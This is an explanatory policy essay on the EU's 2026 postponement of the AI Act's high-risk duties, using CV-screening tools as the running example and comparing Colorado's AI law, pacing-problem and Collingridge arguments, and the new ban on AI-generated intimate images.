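In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the AI rules, and a Commission spokesperson ruled one out. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft package of digital reforms would not postpone the rules. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* records that the Commission published the package nine days later, and it included a postponement.

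The Commission had proposed that the duties for listed uses apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products would have applied 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made these two deadlines the fixed start dates instead. This gave companies a date to plan for, but the duties could no longer start earlier if the standards were finished sooner.

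Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. For eight months, vendors had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing whether the date would change. Those that spent money to comply on time were worse off, at least in the short run, than those that counted on a delay.

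### The reasons for the delay and its critics

In recital 40 of the amending law, the European Union's legislators attributed the postponement mainly to delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act. They concluded that keeping the old date would put the effective application of the duties at risk and could greatly increase costs.

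The argument about costs is plausible, because a vendor that devises its own way to comply might have to redo the work when the standard arrives. But Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that standards are voluntary, whereas the Act cannot work without enforcement structures in the member states. On this view, the governments' delays mattered more than those of the standards bodies. The same governments later voted in the Council for a postponement, which partly made up for their own delays.

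Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). From August 2026, they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Civil society groups opposed the delay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* presents a joint analysis with Amnesty International, Access Now, European Digital Rights and others. The groups argue that public services, employers, police forces and courts already use AI, so postponing the safeguards leaves the people affected unprotected for longer. They also criticise the process as rushed and poorly evidenced, with no proper impact assessment. The dates in the amending law give some support to this criticism, because the Committee of the Regions, which the legislators had to consult, delivered its opinion on the day of the deal.

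More broadly, the groups worry that companies will now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. The Commission made its proposal after the companies sent their letter, which is consistent with that worry but does not prove that lobbying caused the delay. The standards were late, and legislators might have postponed the duties without any letter.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticises the delay, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks its problems lie in its design, so new dates will not fix them. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as health care, policing and education, so one that suits a hospital may be nearly meaningless for a school. Few notified bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. A provider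 that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it when the postponement ends.

Raposo and the campaigners agree that extra time solves little by itself. But the campaigners would have kept the dates and put more effort into guidance and enforcement, while Raposo wants rules that are easier to follow. Raposo's objection about design is harder to test, because nobody can know how well a general standard suits a school until the standard exists.

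Further changes are possible before the duties apply. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* notes that the Commission plans a wider review of the EU's digital rules for the first quarter of 2027. Jean Monnet Saar, a European law platform, published an analysis criticising the Commission for amending the Act piecemeal before it was fully in effect, with technical changes that even specialists find hard to interpret.

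### How much is ready in December 2026

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, listed in its *General FAQ*. By October 2026 only one area, quality management, had a standard with legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The standard began to give a presumption of compliance on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

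This standard can help the vendor of a CV tool organise its testing, but it does not specify how accurate the tool must be or what recruiters must be able to see and change on screen.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as all still drafts in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC had submitted the risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for enquiry in May. The human oversight draft came out in August, and the German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows that the enquiry closed on 7 October.

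The experts now have to work through the comments. If they publish the human oversight standard in April 2027 and it takes three months to go from adoption to legal effect, as the quality management standard did, it would take effect in July. A vendor would then have less than five months to redesign its tool, test it and complete the conformity assessment. Vendors can start from the drafts, but they may have to change their work if the final text differs.

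The draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk are not the only official guidance that is late. The 2024 text of the Act required a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amending law replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before hiring tools must comply. Uuk reports that a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

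Member states had to designate their enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, legislators still cited delays in setting up these authorities as a reason to postpone the duties, but did not state how many countries were late. Uuk also reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting in November 2026, so some supervision has evidently started. But the duties already in force have not yet required authorities to examine the technical file of a hiring tool.

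### Sixteen months of AI progress

The postponement for listed uses lasts 16 months, and AI changes a great deal in that time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely about software. If the trend holds, the growth over the postponement is:

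2^(16 / 3.6) = 2^4.4 ≈ 22

By the end of the postponement, models would therefore complete tasks about 22 times as long as at the start. This factor depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's early 2025 estimate of about seven months would give a factor of about 5.

This trend is more relevant to whether the rules will fit the products than to how dangerous hiring tools become. Experts began drafting the standards in 2023, and by December 2027 vendors may be selling tools that interview applicants and reject them without involving a recruiter. The trend does not mean that a hiring tool becomes 22 times as dangerous, because METR's tasks have little to do with judging applicants and many hiring tools use simpler models that do not improve at this rate. A better model might also rank people more accurately, which would reduce some harms.

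The harm from the delay itself depends on three other quantities:

extra errors = decisions per month × months of delay × reduction in the error rate that the duties would have achieved

Suppose employers use one tool for 10,000 decisions a month, and the duties would have cut its error rate from 5% to 4%. The 16-month delay then leads to 10,000 × 16 × 0.01 = 1,600 extra errors. The number of decisions and the length of the delay are easy to find, but nobody has measured how much the AI Act's duties reduce the error rate. The reduction could be close to zero if vendors treat compliance as paperwork, or negative if the required human review adds more errors than it removes.

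The number of decisions made using high-risk AI is almost certainly growing. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Most of these uses are not high-risk, so the figures show how fast AI is spreading through firms but not how many people it ranks or scores.

### The exemption for systems already on the market

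Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the duties even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, a system already on the market when the duties start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2024 text already included this exemption, and the July 2026 amendment clarified its scope.

A vendor that sells a new CV-screening tool to one employer in November 2027 could sell it to 500 more in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stayed the same. Legislators explained in recital 39 of the amendment that the date of the first sale determines whether the rules apply to every other unit of the same type and model. The employers would apparently not have to appoint trained overseers under Article 26 either, because Article 111(2) covers "operators", a term that includes deployers.

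But this vendor updates its tool every month, and each update could end the exemption. The amendment does not define a significant change. A recital in the 2024 text equates it with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt tool has never had a conformity assessment, so it has no list of planned changes to compare an update with. The answers below are inferences from the wording.

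| Update | Does the exemption end? |
|---|---|
| January 2028: the vendor fixes a security flaw | Almost certainly not |
| March 2028: it retrains the same model on newer applications | Unclear, because the method stays the same but the rankings change |
| June 2028: it replaces the model with a large language model | Probably |
| September 2028: it adds scores for recorded interviews | Probably, because the tool now also does something else |

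A vendor could adjust the scoring slightly every month, so that after two years the tool ranked applicants quite differently even though no single update looked significant. The text has no rule for adding such changes together. A strict authority could rely on recital 39, which describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", but recitals do not bind in the way that articles do.

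The exemption can also discourage improvements. If the vendor discovers that its tool marks down people with career breaks, the best remedy may be to redesign the model. But a redesign could trigger the full set of duties, while leaving the fault alone would not.

There are reasonable arguments for some exemption. Without one, a company would have to reassess or withdraw products that were lawful when it sold them, and hospitals could lose equipment they rely on. The exemption may also soon stop applying to online software, since vendors have to keep changing their products to keep customers. It probably matters more for medical devices, which manufacturers can sell for years with few changes. Their cut-off is 2 August 2028.

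If the same CV tool is intended for public authorities, the vendor and any public authority that uses it, such as a city council, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption for private employers has no end date.

The postponement therefore has effects beyond 2027. Under the original timetable, a CV tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now any hiring tool that enters the market between 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027 can qualify for an exemption. Vendors also have a reason to launch new products just before the cut-off.

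### The laws that bind a hiring tool meanwhile

An exempt tool is still subject to other laws and to the AI Act's own prohibitions, including the ban on inferring people's emotions at work, which the Commission interprets as covering job applicants. A tool that scored how enthusiastic someone looked in a recorded job interview would probably already be illegal.

The GDPR applies whenever the tool processes applicants' personal data. Article 22 limits solely automated decisions. The employer must also tell applicants what it does with their data, and normally has to assess the risks to them before using the tool. If the decision is solely automated, applicants can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about an automated credit check (C-203/22), that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles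 actually applied, and that an algorithm's formula alone is not enough.

EU equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring on grounds including sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, whether a person or a machine causes it. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Penalising career breaks could count as indirect discrimination, since women take more of them.

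Discrimination is hard to prove because the employer has to justify itself only once the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, which one rejected applicant can rarely do. In the *Meister* case (C-415/10) in 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. The documentation and logs required by the AI Act could supply some of the evidence applicants need, which is one reason the Act's delay matters even where discrimination is already illegal.

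The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, so it would cover the tool in the example. People can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. A lost job opportunity is not covered, so a rejected applicant would usually get nothing, although a patient injured by a surgical robot could benefit a great deal.

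Together these laws let people challenge some harmful decisions afterwards, but none requires the vendor to show before the first sale that its tool is accurate and that recruiters can oversee it properly.

### Colorado's law

Colorado, the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, at first moved much faster than the EU. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on 10 April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it just over five weeks later, on 17 May. Polis had reservations and urged legislators to improve the law before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

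The law covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer using a CV tool would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment at least once a year, and would have had to notify applicants and explain rejections. Some small firms would have had lighter duties. Applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

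After a special session in August 2025 failed to produce a compromise on the improvements between technology companies and consumer groups, legislators postponed Colorado's law to 30 June 2026. The federal government added pressure in December 2025, when President Trump criticised the law in an executive order against state regulation of AI.

In May 2026, weeks before the 2024 law's postponed start date, Colorado repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. If that date holds, the first binding duties will begin almost 33 months after the first bill was introduced, although passing the original law took only about one month. Legislators adopted that law before settling disputes over what it should require, and those disputes took up most of the time companies were meant to spend preparing.

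The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept most of them, while Colorado dropped a large part of its own. Colorado's replacement law removes the general duty of care, the risk management programmes and the yearly impact assessments. It keeps notices, explanations of adverse decisions, the correction of data and an opportunity for human review. These protections help individual applicants who realise something went wrong and complain. The impact assessments would have made employers look for discrimination across all their applicants, including those who never complained.

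## Why regulation tends to lag: the argument and its objections

Late standards explain part of the delay in the AI Act's high-risk duties, but many writers on law and technology would have expected something like it anyway. Their argument has five premises:

1. Products change within months, while legislatures take years to act.
2. Rules describe the technology that existed when legislators drafted them.
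3. The harms of a new technology are hard to foresee early on.
4. Once people depend on a technology, changing it is costly.
5. Rules need standards and authorities, which take shape only after the law passes.

The conclusion is that rules for new technology tend to arrive late or fit badly. This is only a tendency, so one quick law does not refute it. The conclusion also doesn't depend on every premise, since slow legislatures and missing standards are enough to make rules late, and outdated descriptions of the technology are enough to make them fit badly. Legislators can't easily solve the problem by starting sooner, because harm is hard to foresee, or by catching up afterwards, because late changes are costly.

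### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is the best-known advocate of the view that law moves too slowly for technology. He calls this the "pacing problem", in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Wallach and Marchant conclude that traditional methods will produce either "no regulation or bad regulation".

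Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that regulation lags because many laws assume that technology and society will stay as they are, and because the institutions that could update those laws are getting slower. Legislatures can deal with only a few issues each session, often act only after a crisis, and may not return to a subject for decades. American agencies must produce more and more analysis before issuing a rule. Courts follow precedent, and a single case can take years. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court ruled on whether Microsoft had abused its market power six years earlier.

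Marchant's clearest example of a bad fit is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. At the time, people thought such substances were rare. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of a possible carcinogen. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the law, which it did in 1996.

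In another example, Congress imposed duties in 1990 on American states whose air contained too much ozone, with stricter duties the further a state exceeded the existing limit. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense.

Both laws aged badly, but not because of new products. In one case, scientists learned more about chemicals that people already ate. The trouble with ozone arose because Congress overlooked a review it had ordered, and more careful drafting could have prevented it. Marchant also cites rising numbers of patents and DNA sequences as evidence that technology is accelerating. But the number of patents can grow while most existing rules still work.

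Legislatures sometimes act quickly. Colorado passed its 2024 law on high-risk AI in just over five weeks. According to *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021), the US Congress responded to deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, about a year after the public first heard of them. It required the director of national intelligence to report foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections or politics. Congress probably acted sooner because politicians were among the likely victims. How long a law takes seems to depend at least as much on who wants it as on the technology.

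### General law applies from the first day

An employer that started using a CV-screening tool in the summer of 2018 already had to comply with equality law and the GDPR. Crootof and Ard think that most existing law applies to most new technologies most of the time, and that real regulatory lags are the exception. Fairfield argues in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

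Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, concludes that legislators should usually leave new technology to general law, such as the law of contract, fraud and compensation for harm. Courts can adapt these rules case by case, while legislators have to guess where a technology is going. Rules written too early can lock in early designs and protect large companies from competition. Dickinson agrees with Marchant that rulemaking is slow, but sees this as a reason to write fewer special rules. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, prefers soft law, meaning non-binding codes and guidelines.

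Relying on general law can leave people bound by a rule for years before anyone knows what it requires. The GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions had applied for five and a half years before the SCHUFA ruling established that it can cover producing a credit score. Until then, a credit agency could reasonably have believed that the limit concerned only the businesses that used its scores. Courts can therefore lag too, although their delays are harder to notice because no statute sets a date for settling such questions.

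General law also depends heavily on victims knowing that something went wrong. If a chatbot makes false accusations against someone, that person can find the statement and sue. Dickinson's argument is strong there but weaker for hiring, where rejected applicants rarely have such evidence.

### Rules about uses and rules about techniques

How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it describes. Crootof and Ard give the example of a park, where a legislature could ban one model of rifle, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. The broader versions cover more future inventions but make it harder to know what is allowed.

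The history of the AI Act gives some support to the idea that rules tied to uses age more slowly than rules tied to techniques. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI with a list of techniques, which legislators dropped before they adopted the Act. The proposal also listed recruitment as a high-risk use, and that entry survived into the 2024 text with few changes, although ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and changed what vendors could build. An employer who chooses between applicants is doing much the same thing whether the software counts keywords or a language model writes an assessment. The comparison is rough and covers only three years.

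A list of uses can still become outdated when people find new ones. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) doubts that drafting alone can solve this problem. Technology-neutral wording may treat existing technologies fairly, but it cannot guarantee that a statute will work well for later ones. Agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the law.

General wording helps keep rules from becoming outdated, but it also leaves them unfinished. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for much of its detail, and those standards are late. If legislators had put that detail in the Act itself, vendors would have needed fewer standards, but the rules would have reflected the technology of 2021.

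Rules do not always have to wait for standards and authorities. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe before selling it. If the tests are unfinished, its sale is delayed and the public remains protected. Under the AI Act, vendors can sell hiring tools while the standards are unfinished. Legislators could have banned sales until the standards were ready, but employers were already using these tools, and a ban would have removed good ones along with bad ones. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for products already on the market when a legislature decides to regulate them.

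### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the passage that made this argument famous. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early designs are still changing and that their effects appear only after large-scale use.

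The first half of the dilemma does not fit hiring tools very well, because people have known about their main danger for decades. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had used a computer program to help decide whom to interview, and that the program marked down women and applicants with non-European names. Even without foreseeing modern AI, people could expect that software trained on past selections might repeat their bias.

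Collingridge's own work allows for this. As Genus and Stirling explain, knowledge of similar past decisions can be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when little is known about the new technology. Regulators know much less about how often today's hiring tools discriminate and how much human oversight helps. Those gaps could justify caution about the details of a rule, but they hardly justify having no rule.

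Collingridge's examples of hard-to-change technologies included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. Such projects take years to build, tie up a lot of money and need special infrastructure. A CV tool has none of these features, and its vendor can change it overnight.

An organisation that uses an AI system can be harder to change than the system itself. Suppose an employer with 10,000 applications a year buys a screening tool and halves its recruitment team. If an authority then orders it to stop using the tool, someone has to read the applications, which at five minutes each would take one person about five months of full-time work. Crootof and Ard describe a similar problem with voting machines and internet-connected home appliances, many of which remain vulnerable to hackers because nobody wants to pay to replace them.

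Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct. He thought society should keep several options open, avoid large fixed costs, and continue looking for mistakes after adopting a technology. An employer could apply this by trying the tool on one type of vacancy first and keeping enough recruiters to manage without it. Genus and Stirling find that researchers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's work.

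They also point out that Collingridge's remedy does not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. In hiring, an employer left to itself may correct too few mistakes, because it pays for the corrections while applicants suffer when mistakes remain.

### Whether "lag" is the right word

Bennett Moses objects to the common image of law losing a race with technology, because it implies that the progress of both can be measured on the same scale. She finds it more useful to ask which of four legal problems a new technology has created. The hiring examples in this table are inferences and do not come from her.

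| Problem | Possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| A new activity needs special rules | No EU duty yet in force makes a vendor prove a CV tool's accuracy before the first sale |
| Existing rules are uncertain | Before SCHUFA, lawyers could disagree about whether a score was itself a decision |
| Existing rules cover too much or too little | Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying if a recruiter is really involved, even one who misses most errors |
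| A rule has lost its purpose | A duty to review every decision could stop reducing errors if the tool became accurate enough |

Only the first problem clearly calls for new legislation. A court can often settle an uncertainty, and a legislature may need to repeal a rule that has lost its purpose. Telling legislators to move faster would not help them choose between these responses.

*Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones, 2017) makes the deeper criticism that the pacing problem assumes technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently and forces society to change. If that were true, the same invention should create similar legal problems everywhere. But the United States granted a patent on the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, while Canada's Supreme Court refused one, even though the two countries' patent laws used almost identical wording.

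Rules for hiring tools vary in a similar way. New York City requires yearly bias audits, while Connecticut chose notices to applicants. Law also influences what companies build. A vendor that expects to need detailed logs, for instance, will probably design its product to keep them.

To analyse such cases, Crootof and Ard ask whether an existing rule applies, whether it still serves its purpose, and who should decide. For example, a speed limit may be unnecessary for a driverless car if the limit exists because human drivers react slowly, but it still makes sense if it exists to save fuel.

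The value of human review in hiring also depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch errors, its value depends on how well recruiters catch them and how accurate the tool is. A more accurate tool would not make review obsolete, however, if the purpose is to let applicants put their case to a person.

These critics show that "technology moved too fast" is often a poor explanation. It does not explain why New York and Connecticut chose different rules, or why EU governments were late in setting up authorities. But lag is still a useful measurement. For any particular duty, one can count the years between a product's first use and the date the duty starts to apply, and people go without that protection during those years.

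### Delay as a choice

Some rules are late because someone wanted to delay them. Crootof and Ard explain this with public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. When a technology does a little harm to many people, few of them have enough at stake to organise. The companies that profit from it are fewer and have much more to lose, so they tend to lobby harder.

Leaded petrol is their main example. Scientists recognised the health risks in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists delayed regulation for more than 50 years, partly by obscuring the evidence of harm. Neither ignorance nor rapid innovation can explain such a long delay. Rejected job applicants are even less able to organise than people who breathed in lead, because many do not know that software assessed them.

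There is good evidence of lobbying on the AI Act's content. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The report drew on documents obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. The text that Parliament approved that month did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk.

The evidence on timing, which includes the European companies' letter of July 2025, is less detailed. Philip Haynes, a public policy scholar writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* in November 2026, says that big technology companies also lobbied for more time. He adds that most member states supported adjusting the timetable, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI. Because governments had their own reasons to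 want a delay and the standards were also late, it is hard to say how much difference the lobbying made.

Companies do not always lobby for less regulation. Dickinson warns that the largest technology firms can shape the rules meant to constrain them, and then benefit when smaller competitors struggle to comply. Lobbying can therefore make rules poorly suited to their purpose as well as late.

It also affects which mistakes legislators correct. If a rule wrongly restricts a safe product, the companies that make the product have a strong reason to fight the rule. Crootof and Ard expect much less pressure for change when the law wrongly treats a harmful product as safe. Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties and cut some of the burdens before companies had to comply, which fits this pattern.

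### When waiting is worth it

Waiting can also be sensible. In the late 1960s and 1970s, international lawyers expected governments to be able to control the weather soon, and some proposed entirely new legal regimes for it, but the technology never arrived. Crootof and Ard use this case to show how much effort legislators can save by waiting.

A simple sum shows when waiting pays. Suppose a rule would prevent harm worth H million euros in its first year. If legislators act now, there is a 40% chance that the rule fits badly, which would cost €30 million. If they wait a year, they learn enough to write a rule that fits. On average, acting now costs:

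0.40 × 30 = 12

Waiting costs H, the harm that the rule would have prevented. It is therefore better to wait only if H is below 12.

The threshold changes if the assumptions do:

| Assumption | Waiting is better only if H is below |
|---|---|
| The original example | 12 |
| After a year, the chance of a bad fit is still 25% | (0.40 − 0.25) × 30 = 4.5 |
| Legislators can correct a bad rule quickly, so it costs only 10 | 0.40 × 10 = 4 |
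| Employers come to depend on the product, which adds 5 to the cost of acting later | 12 − 5 = 7 |

Each of these changes weakens the case for waiting. The third row applies Collingridge's advice to the law itself, because acting early is less risky when legislators can easily undo their mistakes. A greater risk of a bad fit would strengthen the case for waiting. If that risk were 80%, the threshold in the original example would rise to 24.

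Irreversible harm can make waiting the worse choice. If H is 8, waiting looks better when only the first year's harm is counted. But if that harm also causes €2 million of damage a year for the next ten years, waiting costs 8 + (10 × 2) = 28, and a better rule next year would not undo the damage. Some harm in hiring may be irreversible, since a graduate who misses a first job can earn less for years.

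Acting early can also cause irreversible harm, which should be weighed against the harm of waiting. Crootof and Ard note that more testing of cancer treatments may prevent deaths from side effects but can also lead to the deaths of patients who would have benefited. Similarly, delaying a good hiring tool does lasting damage if the tool would have found jobs for people whom recruiters overlook.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if somebody learns something from it. The EU's postponement gives experts time to finish the standards, which should make a bad fit less likely. But it delays the registration, logging and monitoring duties that would have shown regulators how hiring tools perform. Crootof and Ard point out that a legislature can impose limited duties early to gather information. If vendors had to report their test results while the experts worked on the standards, regulators could learn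 more from the delay.

Nobody has good figures for how much harm the AI Act's duties would prevent or how likely those duties are to fit badly, so the calculation cannot establish whether the postponement was right. It does show that the risk of getting the rules wrong is not enough to justify a delay. Supporters of a delay also have to argue that the harm in the meantime is small and that the extra time will improve the rules.

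### The ban on AI-generated intimate images

The law that postponed the high-risk duties also contains a counterexample to the claim that regulation lags. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and a related ban covers child sexual abuse material. Legislators added these bans while negotiating the amendment. The bans applied from 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment entered into force and little more than a year after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

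EU legislators acted quickly once they took up the problem, but the harm had already been known for years. In June 2019, journalists at *Vice* reported on DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The ban began to apply more than seven years after that report.

The speed was possible partly because the harm was easy to see and hard to defend. In early 2026, there was an international outcry when people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Haynes reports that Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the amendment, called for a ban on such apps. A bill with a firm deadline was also already on its way, because companies that wanted the high-risk duties postponed needed the amendment to pass before August.

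The ban also built on existing law. The AI Act already had a list of prohibited practices, with fines attached. The European Union's legislators note in the recitals that the ban is in line with existing directives on child sexual abuse and violence against women, and that the same conduct may already be a crime. For the most obvious cases, they could describe the forbidden result without waiting for a technical standard, so an app whose purpose is to undress people without their consent is illegal however it works.

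The ban is less simple for general image generators because it also covers systems not meant to produce such images, if they foreseeably and repeatably can and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The recitals suggest measures such as filtering, training the system to refuse, and detecting abuse, and call for providers to keep up with the state of the art. Providers and authorities may disagree about what is adequate. Legislators accepted that uncertainty, but for high-risk systems they treated missing standards and guidance as a reason to wait.

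Much of this does not apply to human oversight. The ban covers what a system produces, so an investigator can test a system by trying to make it produce the prohibited images. Oversight duties require vendors to design tools that people can oversee and employers to train staff, and no single output shows whether a recruiter can catch a tool's errors. A biased ranking also gives news outlets no shocking image to publish. And because hiring tools have benefits, legislators cannot simply prohibit them.

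But some oversight duties are simple enough to apply early. An employer does not need a European standard to tell applicants that it uses a CV tool, or to give recruiters the authority to overrule a score. Legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for these duties and postponed only those that depend on technical standards. Oversight would have been only partial, because employers would still have needed adequate instructions from their vendors to train recruiters properly, but it would have applied 16 months sooner.

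## Whether oversight duties fit general-purpose models and AI agents

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mainly had in view systems with a stated purpose and a separate result for each case, such as a score for each applicant. Employers can now screen CVs with a chatbot that has no fixed purpose, or hand much of their recruitment to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions with little supervision. A rule keeps pace with such changes if it passes three tests:

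- Coverage: the rule still applies to the system.
- Feasibility: providers and deployers can still carry out the duties.
- Effect: compliance still reduces the risk.

An oversight rule can apply to an AI system without being feasible or effective. A duty to read every job application would cover a tool that processes a million of them, but no employer could carry it out. A duty to show recruiters a warning about automation bias is feasible at any scale, but may have no effect.

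### When a chatbot is a high-risk system

The high-risk duties apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, and its provider has separate duties. A chatbot or CV tool built on the model is a system. But a chatbot's intended purpose, which determines its risk class, is hard to define, because the same product can write a poem and rank job applicants.

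Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system would then be high-risk. To avoid this, a provider must describe any limits clearly and concretely in all its materials, from the contract to the advertising. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls the approach in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and points out that many providers advertise their products for recruitment.

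The legal basis for this default is uncertain. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use", and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably specified nothing about it. The definition refers only to the provider, so it does not match DLA Piper's suggestion that the user defines the purpose of a multi-purpose tool. The user's choice matters under Article 25 instead.

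A provider that accepted high-risk status for a general chatbot would have to show that the chatbot was accurate enough to rank applicants, score borrowers, mark exams and evaluate evidence. Most providers will probably exclude such uses, and the duties would then fall on customers who use the chatbot for these purposes anyway. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, already advises providers to review their instructions and marketing.

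### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), an employer that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, and this rule also covers general-purpose systems. The legal blog post *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) notes that an employer can become a provider without developing anything. Using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or creating an agent that sifts CVs, can be enough. The answers below are inferences from the Act and the draft guidelines.

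| What the employer does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Buys a CV tool that a vendor built on another company's model | Deployer; the vendor is the provider |
| Sets up a chatbot whose provider excludes hiring, and has it score every CV | Provider |
| Does the same with a chatbot whose provider markets it for hiring | Deployer, because the purpose has not changed |
| Has a chatbot copy the contents of CVs into a standard form | Probably exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
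| Has one recruiter who pastes in a single CV and asks for an opinion | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because asking one improvised question may not count as changing a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when occasional use becomes a change of purpose.

An employer that uses a chatbot for hiring, even though the chatbot's provider has excluded that use, takes on all of a provider's duties for a product it did not build. The exclusion also frees the chatbot's provider from having to help, so the employer must meet those duties with little information about the product. In practice, it would have to stop using the chatbot for hiring or buy a tool made for that purpose. Data Protection Report recommends internal policies and, ideally, technical controls to prevent staff from accidentally turning their employer into a provider.

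The rules therefore cover general-purpose systems fairly well. They apply according to how a system is used, so an employer cannot avoid them by choosing a chatbot over a CV-screening tool. But a personnel manager who has a chatbot rank 50 applicants may not realize that the Act treats this as a high-risk use.

### What a vendor can learn about another company's model

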